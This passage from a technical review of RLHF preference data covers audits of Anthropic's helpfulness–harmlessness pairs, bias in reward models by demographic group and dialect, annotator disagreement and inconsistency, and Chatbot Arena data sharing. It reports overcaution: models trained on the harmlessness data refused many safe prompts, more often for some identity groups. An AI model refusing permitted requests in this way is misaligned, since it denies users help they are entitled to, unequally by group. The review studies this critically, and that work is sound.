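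Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. Reward models trained mainly on one half of the dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both largely solved this, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

### What the "harmless" answers contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the preferred answers in the harmlessness half, a random tenth, and sorted them into three groups:

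- 11.8% were acceptable: the model declined, or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful: the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and had won only because the alternative was worse.

The auditors labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. But their broad findings are what one would expect from a collection method that asked people to choose between two replies from a weak model to hostile prompts.

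The audit's findings are consistent with workers having chosen correctly, because the less harmful of two replies can still be harmful. The Bradley–Terry formula still applies when both replies are bad. Problems arise when a developer reads "preferred" as "good" or trains a model to imitate the preferred answers directly. Reward models are affected more subtly, because many of these pairs train them to score a confused reply above a harmful one, but few examples train them to score a good refusal above a confused reply.

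The red-teaming prompts were just as uneven. Some were about violent crimes, while others were about farts or what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no label for severity, so all the pairs count equally.

To see what models learn from these data, the auditors trained three older models without extensive safety training (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B). They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. They trained one version of each model on only the helpfulness half, a second on the full dataset, and a third on the dataset without prompts that contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table gives refusal rates on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound unsafe.

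| Model and training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2, without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia, full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
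| OPT, without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness half taught models to refuse unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, but they also refused many safe ones. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted may be confused replies like those in the data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, and in 0.1% of those from the version trained on the helpfulness half alone.

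The refusals also differed by demographic group. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% of those with "older". They attribute the gap to the model linking certain groups with harm, because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half of the dataset, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half.

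Removing the prompts with identity terms lowered GPT-2's refusals for almost every group, as this explanation predicts. But the filtered GPT-2 refused less overall, even on unsafe prompts, so part of the improvement is a general drop in refusals. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts on XSTest did not fall. The data are a likely cause of the unequal refusals, at least in small models with no other safety training, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between groups comes from the identity terms.

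### What "26% alignment resistance" measures

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on the same pairs. They define alignment resistance as the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected, which is one minus the model's accuracy. They found a rate of 26% across all 160,800 pairs, although the abstract reads as if the rate covered only the pairs on which a language model disagreed with the human label.

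The reward model was a small one, with 435 million parameters, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. An earlier version, which had not seen Anthropic's pairs, got 43% of them wrong. Training corrected 26% of all pairs, left 18% wrong and turned another 8% from right to wrong.

"Resistance" is a strong word for this. In experiments by Le and colleagues, a much larger Llama reward model picked the preferred answer in 72.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, about the same as the 74% Revel and colleagues found, although the Llama model was tested on pairs held out of training and theirs on the training pairs themselves. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample, so a reward model that reproduced every label would be learning a good deal of noise.

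Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each answer was helpful and harmless. In 73% of the pairs, it found no difference between the two answers. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. So questionable labels probably account for some of the 26%. The rest could be the reward model's errors, or errors it shares with GPT-4 Turbo, and the study has no further human labels to show which.

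Training on Anthropic's pairs did move the model in the intended direction. With other features held equal, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

### Whose opinions reward models match

A small group of US workers with degrees supplied most of these labels, so reward models trained on them may reflect those workers' views. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested how well seven open reward models agree with different parts of the public. Five had Anthropic's pairs in their training mixtures: the three from OpenAssistant (including the DeBERTa model in SEAL), Ultra and LLM-Blender. The other two were Beaver, trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and Starling, trained on rankings by GPT-4.

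Elle took 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and had each model score every possible answer. Elle converted the scores to percentages with a softmax, which extends the σ formula to more than two options, and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A second dataset, PRISM, also records who its participants are. The match with all PRISM respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. The match varied more between models than between groups.

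The order of the groups was fairly stable across models, however. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means every model ranked the groups identically. It was 0.91 among income groups but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. The models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high.

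That hardly describes Anthropic's regular workers. It looks more like what earlier research found in language models before any preference training, which *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) summarises as a match with low-income people of moderate views. The opinions may therefore come more from pretraining than from the labels. They may also be partly an artefact of the method, because if a model gives all the options similar scores, the softmax produces nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to the answers of whichever group is most divided.

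Three OpenAssistant models that had learned from Anthropic's pairs differed on questions where one answer relies on a stereotype. The DeBERTa model tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while the two Pythia models tended to choose "unknown", so these results don't show that a single dataset is responsible either.

Elle then tried to use prompts to make the reward models score answers as members of a target group would. One method added a short self-description to the question, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the last added an answered survey question about the person. The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, all small, and most models matched the target group better without steering.

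### Scores for African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how reward models handle dialect. They took 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, mostly in what they call White Mainstream English, and used software rules to rewrite them in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds. They kept the original preferences as the correct answers. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

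Some of the errors are serious. One model scored a refusal above a reply that gave a number when the request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

A second test compared the scores each model gave to the same answer in mainstream English and in African American Language. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, with medium to large effect sizes (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference.

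The mixed result weakens the case that the models generally score the dialect lower. Dialect speakers had rated the output of one of the rewriting tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the low scores may be partly due to awkward wording. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because most were tweets and the models scored them without a prompt. The loss of accuracy is better evidence of harm to users, because in that test the model compares two answers that were both rewritten in the same way.

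Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models favoured a reply in mainstream English, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Whether this is a fault depends on what speakers of African American Language want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which such speakers rated a chatbot using African American Language as less trustworthy than one using standard English.

Models lost accuracy whether or not they were trained on Anthropic's dataset, so it can't be the whole cause. RM-Mistral-7B and the Tulu 2.5 reward model, whose training mixtures included Anthropic's pairs, lost 2 and 7 points. Tulu-2-DPO-7B and Eurus-RM-7B, which learned from other preference data, lost 5 and 4. Mire and colleagues point to a general scarcity of African American Language in preference datasets.

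### Annotators disappear from the reports

This detail about Anthropic's workers is available only because the company published it. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Only two papers, both from 2022, gave the demographics of their annotators: the one by Bai and colleagues, and OpenAI's on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. About half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters were under 35. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described tests for screening annotators but did not give their number or backgrounds.

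Xu and colleagues conclude from this survey that the major developers "virtually stopped" reporting such details after 2022. The 2025 reports that Chalkidis covers, including those for Claude 4, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and GPT-5, are consistent with this. The Claude 4 report mentions that outside platforms recruit and manage the workers, but not who the workers are. The survey stops in September 2025, so it does not show whether any developer has reported more in 2026.

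Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy. Reports now concentrate on new abilities and test results, and developers increasingly train on model-generated data. If models supply the labels, the backgrounds of human annotators matter less directly, but the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not make clear whether their developers still use human labels.

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers treat a preference dataset like an opinion survey. Developers would define the population it should represent, recruit by quota and record each annotator's background so that researchers could reweight the labels later. Anthropic's 2022 account was unusually open but did not meet this standard. Its survey counted each worker once, although a few workers supplied most of the data. The survey was also anonymous, so nobody can check whether workers from different backgrounds chose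 differently.

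## Disagreement between annotators and within one annotator: MultiPref, PRISM and PluriHarms

The public dataset MultiPref allows a version of the check that was impossible with Anthropic's anonymous survey. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its roughly 10,000 preference pairs, and the dataset records every annotator's choice and which group they belonged to. Annotators could call a pair a tie or mark one answer as slightly or significantly better.

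### Two pools of annotators, one ranking

On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group chose a winner while the other called a tie.

Using only unanimous pairs removes one source of spurious disagreement, the rule a researcher chooses for breaking ties within a pool. It does not remove luck, because two people can easily agree by chance. Suppose crowdworkers and experts have identical preferences and, leaving ties aside, each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 82% of the time. The share of unanimous pairs with opposite winners would then be

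2 × 0.82² × 0.18² / (0.82² + 0.18²)² = 0.088

which is close to the observed 9.2%. So the reversals alone don't show that experts want something different from crowdworkers. They do show that a developer who had hired the other pool would have trained on the opposite label for about one in eleven of even the clearest pairs. The figures are similar for MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing chatbots. Its authors and the experts they recruited differed on 30.5% of 246 unanimous comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

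Yet on both datasets, the choice of pool did not change the ranking of the six models that wrote the answers. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 1.00, its maximum.

The rankings matched because a model's win rate is an average over many prompts, so a reversal that helps the model on one prompt tends to cancel a reversal that hurts it on another. Changing pools typically moved a win rate by only about 1.9 percentage points. The match was also partly luck, since two neighbouring models were just 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. At least one model changed position in 28% of random resamples of the pairs. Longer leaderboards have smaller gaps between neighbours, so with the same amount of movement, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of changing, and a ranking of twenty would almost certainly change.

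A reward model is less protected from annotator disagreement than a leaderboard is. Its training loss is computed on each labelled pair, so a reversed label moves the two scores in the wrong direction for that prompt, and there may be no other label on the prompt to correct them. Training averages over similar pairs, but the Pythia experiment showed that this helps only when the reversals are random. If experts and crowdworkers consistently differ on something, such as how much detail an answer needs, a reward model will learn the preference of whichever group supplied its labels, even if the leaderboard is the same for both groups.

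Replacing the annotators with a language model still favors one group over the other. The three models used as judges all agreed more closely with the crowdworkers than with the experts.

### Ten causes of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, annotators rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging when annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The HelpSteer2 disagreements had not been public, because the original release left out the pairs with high disagreement and merged the remaining labels.

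Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which each cause applied. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
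| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Saying the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

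In one prompt with an unclear task, the user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other printed only a command prompt. In a typical disagreement over style, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators also split over a refusal to list acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet. In an example of the last class, the user wanted an efficient algorithm for a problem in number theory. One answer named a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes, but neither method does what the user asked.

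More than 75% of the disagreements involved length, technical level, unclear prompts or similar factors, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not error. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes for another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A large difference in length may also divide people with stable, opposite tastes, or it may lead one person to choose the long answer one day and the short one the next. MultiPref has one label per person for each pair, which is too few to separate these effects.

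### Reward models and split votes

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, built on Llama-3-8B, scores two answers closer together when annotators disagree about which is better. They trained one version on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and another on all the individual labels. For held-out pairs, they recorded the probability each model gave to the answer it favoured.

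| Held-out MultiPref pairs | Number of pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Annotators diverged | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The models were somewhat less confident about ties, but they were as confident about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs they agreed on, and even more confident when annotators had strong, opposite preferences. Training on every label lowered confidence for all types of pair but didn't change this pattern. The result was slightly better on HelpSteer2, where the model trained on majority labels averaged 75.1% confidence on pairs that annotators agreed on and 72.2% on pairs that divided them.

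The Bradley–Terry formula can represent an even split with two equal scores, so it doesn't force this result. But the model has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people, and it evidently did not learn to. A likely reason is that the features that divide annotators, such as a big difference in length or format, also strongly affect a reward model's scores.

Training a chatbot on these rewards would magnify the gaps, as in the earlier example of formal and casual answers. At 66.3% and with β at 0.1, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would almost never give the less favoured one, even if half the annotators wanted it.

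Language models acting as judges also tended to pick a clear winner when annotators disagreed about a pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that this penalises a chatbot whose developer has told it to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, or to refuse when some users would object to an answer.

### One person asked twice

A split vote calls for several rewards if the dissenters would dissent again, and just more labels if they wouldn't. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to ask whether a label reflects any preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people, asked the same policy question months apart, gave answers that were barely correlated. They had no opinion on the issue but answered anyway. Later experiments found that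 people often form a preference only when asked for one, so describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

From this literature, Ghafouri and colleagues take four categories of response:

| Category | What lies behind the label | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but must answer | Ask again later: the answers vary widely |
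| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the substance: the answer changes |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the item or the scale, or understands "helpful" differently from others | Look for illogical ratings of clear-cut items, and compare or interview groups of annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude or taste | The answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's related answers |

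Asking an annotator the same question again cannot detect every fault. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer very consistently, but a developer who meant "informative" will misread all of those labels.

In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies from 1 to 100 during their own conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues first searched this dataset for pairs of nearly identical prompts where the same person had rated the replies at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs, about a fifth of all the similar pairs, with an average difference of 34 points.

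Most of these are not contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 cases, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the other 71 cases the person was rating a different reply, so a different score is not inconsistent. For their detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues keep only the 44 cases in which the replies were identical and came from the same model. Among these, one annotator rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, each time as a reply to "Hello".

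They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preference cases, the same person rated a non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the artefact cases, a reply that just repeated the user's message scored 47 one time and 1 another.

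These shares reflect the content of the conversations more than the annotators' minds. All 44 cases failed the repetition test, which was supposed to identify non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them by reading the content and judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes and that none of those on subjective or value-laden content were. They treat this as support for the categories, but they had assigned the categories partly by type of content, so a strong association was inevitable.

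PRISM participants also saw replies from several models at once. A rater might reasonably give a greeting 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to three equally good greetings, and the difference would then come from the scale rather than from inconsistent judgment. The analysis also leaves out every repeated rating that differed by less than 15 points, so it cannot show how common non-attitudes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. PRISM does show that large reversals on identical text occur, including in trivial exchanges.

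### When similar prompts deserve different ratings

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains no repeated prompts. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built it to study disagreement about harm. A language model rewrote each of 5,692 prompts in 11 versions, from completely benign to plainly harmful, and an algorithm selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. For each selected prompt, 100 US workers on the recruitment site Prolific imagined that an AI assistant had answered it accurately and helpfully, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from a question about the weather in Seattle to a request for help with trafficking children.

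Everyone rated all 150 prompts in a random order, and the median worker took 65 minutes. Li and colleagues excluded eight others who failed attention checks.

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set. They report that 91 of the 100 annotators rated at least one pair 15 or more points apart, but they also judge that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differ in how harmful they are. In one of those four pairs, one prompt is about gaining the trust of children under 12 online and the other is about gaining the trust of 14- to 16-year-olds, so a careful annotator may be right to rate them 15 points apart.

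The other three pairs, which they consider equivalent, are better evidence. In 16.7% of the comparisons on these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

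Even so, the three pairs are not perfectly matched. In one, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the second asks for detailed steps to discover an app's vulnerabilities. In another pair, about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason for a lower rating. By that rule, the security prompts are not equivalent either. The average ratings of the reactor prompts differ by 15 points, so annotators as a group saw some difference between them. Just 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart on the only pair without technical or dangerous content, which asks where Goldman Sachs executives studied.

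For the four unequal pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues decided in advance which prompt was worse, but in 7.9% of the comparisons annotators rated the other prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points. Some of these reversals look like mistakes, such as when one annotator gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Others could be reasonable. The self-injury pair had the most reversals (11.2%), and an annotator who suspects that "to avoid them" is a pretext might well rate that prompt as more harmful.

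Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain the swings, because the same annotators passed the attention checks and separated obviously harmful prompts from obviously harmless ones. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but three checks would easily miss a few lapses among 150 ratings. They also ran their own small survey with reworded prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) were inconsistent.

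### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The boldest claim in the analysis is that inconsistency changes which prompts count as harmful. To measure it, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as those involving economic harm. They then calculated, for each annotator and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same annotator's ratings

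using sets of the same size. They read a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio of 1 or more as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, and that counting everyone equally gives their judgements too much weight.

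But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and the prompts in PluriHarms differ in harm by design. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm and 20 to every prompt about politics has a ratio of 0. A second annotator, who looks at what each prompt asks for and spreads the ratings from 10 to 90 within both themes, has a ratio of about 1. The second has followed the dataset's design more closely, yet a filter based on the ratio would remove that person first. The ratio measures how far an annotator judges by topic. Annotators with a high ratio could include people with no stable view of harm, but they also include people who pay attention to the details of a request.

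On this reading, the correlation with strictness has an ordinary explanation. An annotator who thinks any question about weapons or self-harm is dangerous will give uniformly high ratings to them, while one who thinks most such questions are innocent will give high ratings only to the worst.

The headline figure of 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed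 it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, even though the 11 prompts flipped when the supposedly reliable low-ratio annotators were left out.

An 11% flip rate would still matter to a developer. But flips are unusually likely in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues drew 64% of its prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a modest change in the average can reverse the verdict.

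This kind of filtering would hardly change the demographic mix. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, and found no useful predictor. They take this as reassurance that inconsistency is not confined to any particular group.

Similar demographics before and after filtering are weak reassurance about whose judgement survives, because demographics explain little of the variation in harm ratings. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. But all the demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings (6.9% with interactions between traits), while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. This filter would therefore remove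 many of the more lenient annotators while leaving the pool's demographics much the same. A developer who wants stricter labels can choose them openly, whereas removing lenient people for being "inconsistent" makes that choice look like quality control.

### Tired and distressed raters

Some of the variation within one person may come from working conditions. In *PluriHarms*, a person read dozens of prompts about cruelty and crime in about an hour. Commercial annotators may do such work for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material or stressful conditions changes what annotators prefer. They expect strained annotators to favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally but are slow to offer practical help.

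They argue that strain would act as a consistent bias, which more labels do not remove. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the share of labels for that answer rises by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, an even split becomes 53% for the validating answer, and the fitted score gap is 0.12. After RLHF with β at 0.1, even this small gap would lead a model that had been equally likely to give either answer to give the validating one 77% of the time.

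Annotators who work for the same vendor, on the same shifts and with the same material may also be affected in the same way. This makes their labels less informative than their number suggests, though it does not increase the average bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Agreement checks would not reveal the problem, because annotators who share a bias agree with each other.

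All of these values are illustrative. The paper contains no data on annotators, and the evidence it cites of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from people comparing chatbot answers. Only one of its five predictions is directly about annotators. It is that they should prefer unconditional validation more strongly as they see more distressing content, and testing this requires companies' internal records.

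The proposed pilot study would look for the predicted style in the outputs of three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, using 200 prompts about subjects such as grief, loneliness and ordinary facts. It would not fill the gap, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu 3's newly generated comparisons, so a positive result could not show that tired people caused the style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot only tests their measuring instrument.

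A simpler test would use timestamps and annotator identities, which a company with its own annotation platform should have. If annotators' preferences drift during a shift, or change after a run of distressing prompts, the company should be able to detect this after controlling for differences between prompts. Random ordering, as in PluriHarms, makes this much easier because later prompts are then not systematically harder than earlier ones.

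### Discard, re-ask or model the difference

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding or down-weighting labels that reflect non-attitudes. For an exchange of greetings, this loses nothing but may not gain much either. If annotators are indifferent and choose at random, half the labels go to each answer and the fitted score gap is zero, which is correct. Indifferent annotators distort the scores when they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer. The "no preference" button mentioned earlier addresses that problem more directly than a filter.

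Discarding all of an annotator's labels requires stronger evidence than the inconsistency ratio. Having annotators label some of the same items twice gives better evidence and is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 items in between. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeated items are needed to judge one annotator. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They have not tested whether filtering or reweighting labels on this basis produces a better reward model.

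Constructed preferences are a reason to ask again in a different way. The annotator who scored the same reply about Kanye West both 87 and 54 might have been more consistent if asked separately whether it was fair and whether it was useful. For other judgements, it may be necessary to word the question several ways and average the answers. When the prompt was unclear, as in about a fifth of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a better question won't help much because the annotator still doesn't know what the user wanted. Measurement artefacts require fixing the instructions or the scale before anyone answers again. If strain turns out to affect labels, the obvious re-test is to give the same annotators the same pairs after a rest.

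When annotators are each consistent but disagree with one another, the developer has to model the difference or decide whose preference wins. Zhang and colleagues tried the first option with a reward model that learns from every annotator's label and predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. Its AUROC for distinguishing pairs of answers that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on was 0.16 higher than a standard reward model's (guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1). A developer can use the model to predict that people will disagree, but not to identify which of those people is the current user.

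That requires information about the individual, and PluriHarms offers some evidence that such information helps. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict the same person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points. When it saw the average ratings of all the annotators instead, the error was 25.4 points, close to the 26.3 it had with no examples. If individual ratings were mostly non-attitudes, a person's own past ratings could not have helped this much. Some of the gain may come from learning how each person uses the scale, since a habitually strict rater is easy to predict without any insight into their values. All the ratings also came from one sitting, so they don't show whether people would answer the same way days later. A three-day repeat test of memory preferences, described below with user profiles, examines that question.

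## Chatbot Arena votes and curated public pairs: style mistaken for quality

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects prompts and votes from anyone who visits its website. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous chatbots, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each chatbot rather than each answer, and publishes the ranking.

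The prompts are real in that somebody wanted to see the answer, but the visitors are self-selected and not typical users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as leaning towards software developers, who like to test chatbots with puzzles and mathematics. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. Prompts also cannot exceed 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents.

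### Who receives the data

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt Arena sends to it. Arena collects the votes and has published some of them and shared others with developers on request. When Singh and colleagues did their study, a developer could ask for 20% of the data involving its models.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. Many of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They estimated that OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had another 8.9%. These shares measure exposure to prompts, not how many votes a developer holds, and two developers can receive the same prompt.

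Some of the imbalance came from Arena showing certain models more often. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Developers could also test several unreleased versions at once, and Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

To measure how much Arena data help a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, each time on about 166,000 examples, and varied only the share that came from Arena. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, where GPT-4o chose between each model's answer and one from Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the models on questions from a different distribution, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

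| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The often-quoted gain of 112% is the relative increase in win rate against Llama, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The lower figure is for the same Cohere model trained without Arena data, and the best version only matched Llama.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit is specific to Arena. MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion, because nobody would expect training on conversations to add much factual knowledge. Conversations with a different group of users would have been a better comparison. The experiment also used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers, so it provides little evidence about how well the votes work as labels for a reward model.

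LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the site's former name, objects that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection if the 112% is presented as a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena data. LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the study put it at 8.8%. The two sides mostly disagree about definitions, since the study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%.

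The Decoder quotes the operators' broader defence that it is "a positive thing" if the data help models suit millions of people. But the version that suits Arena's voters may not be the one a developer releases. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 entry "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the site.

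Arena has since changed some of its rules, mostly those concerning the fairness of the ranking. If it collected a model's votes before release, it now marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased versions, and Arena still gives them conversation data from these tests to help improve the models. The policy no longer mentions the limit of 20% of votes in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it replaced.

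### Reward models trained on Arena votes

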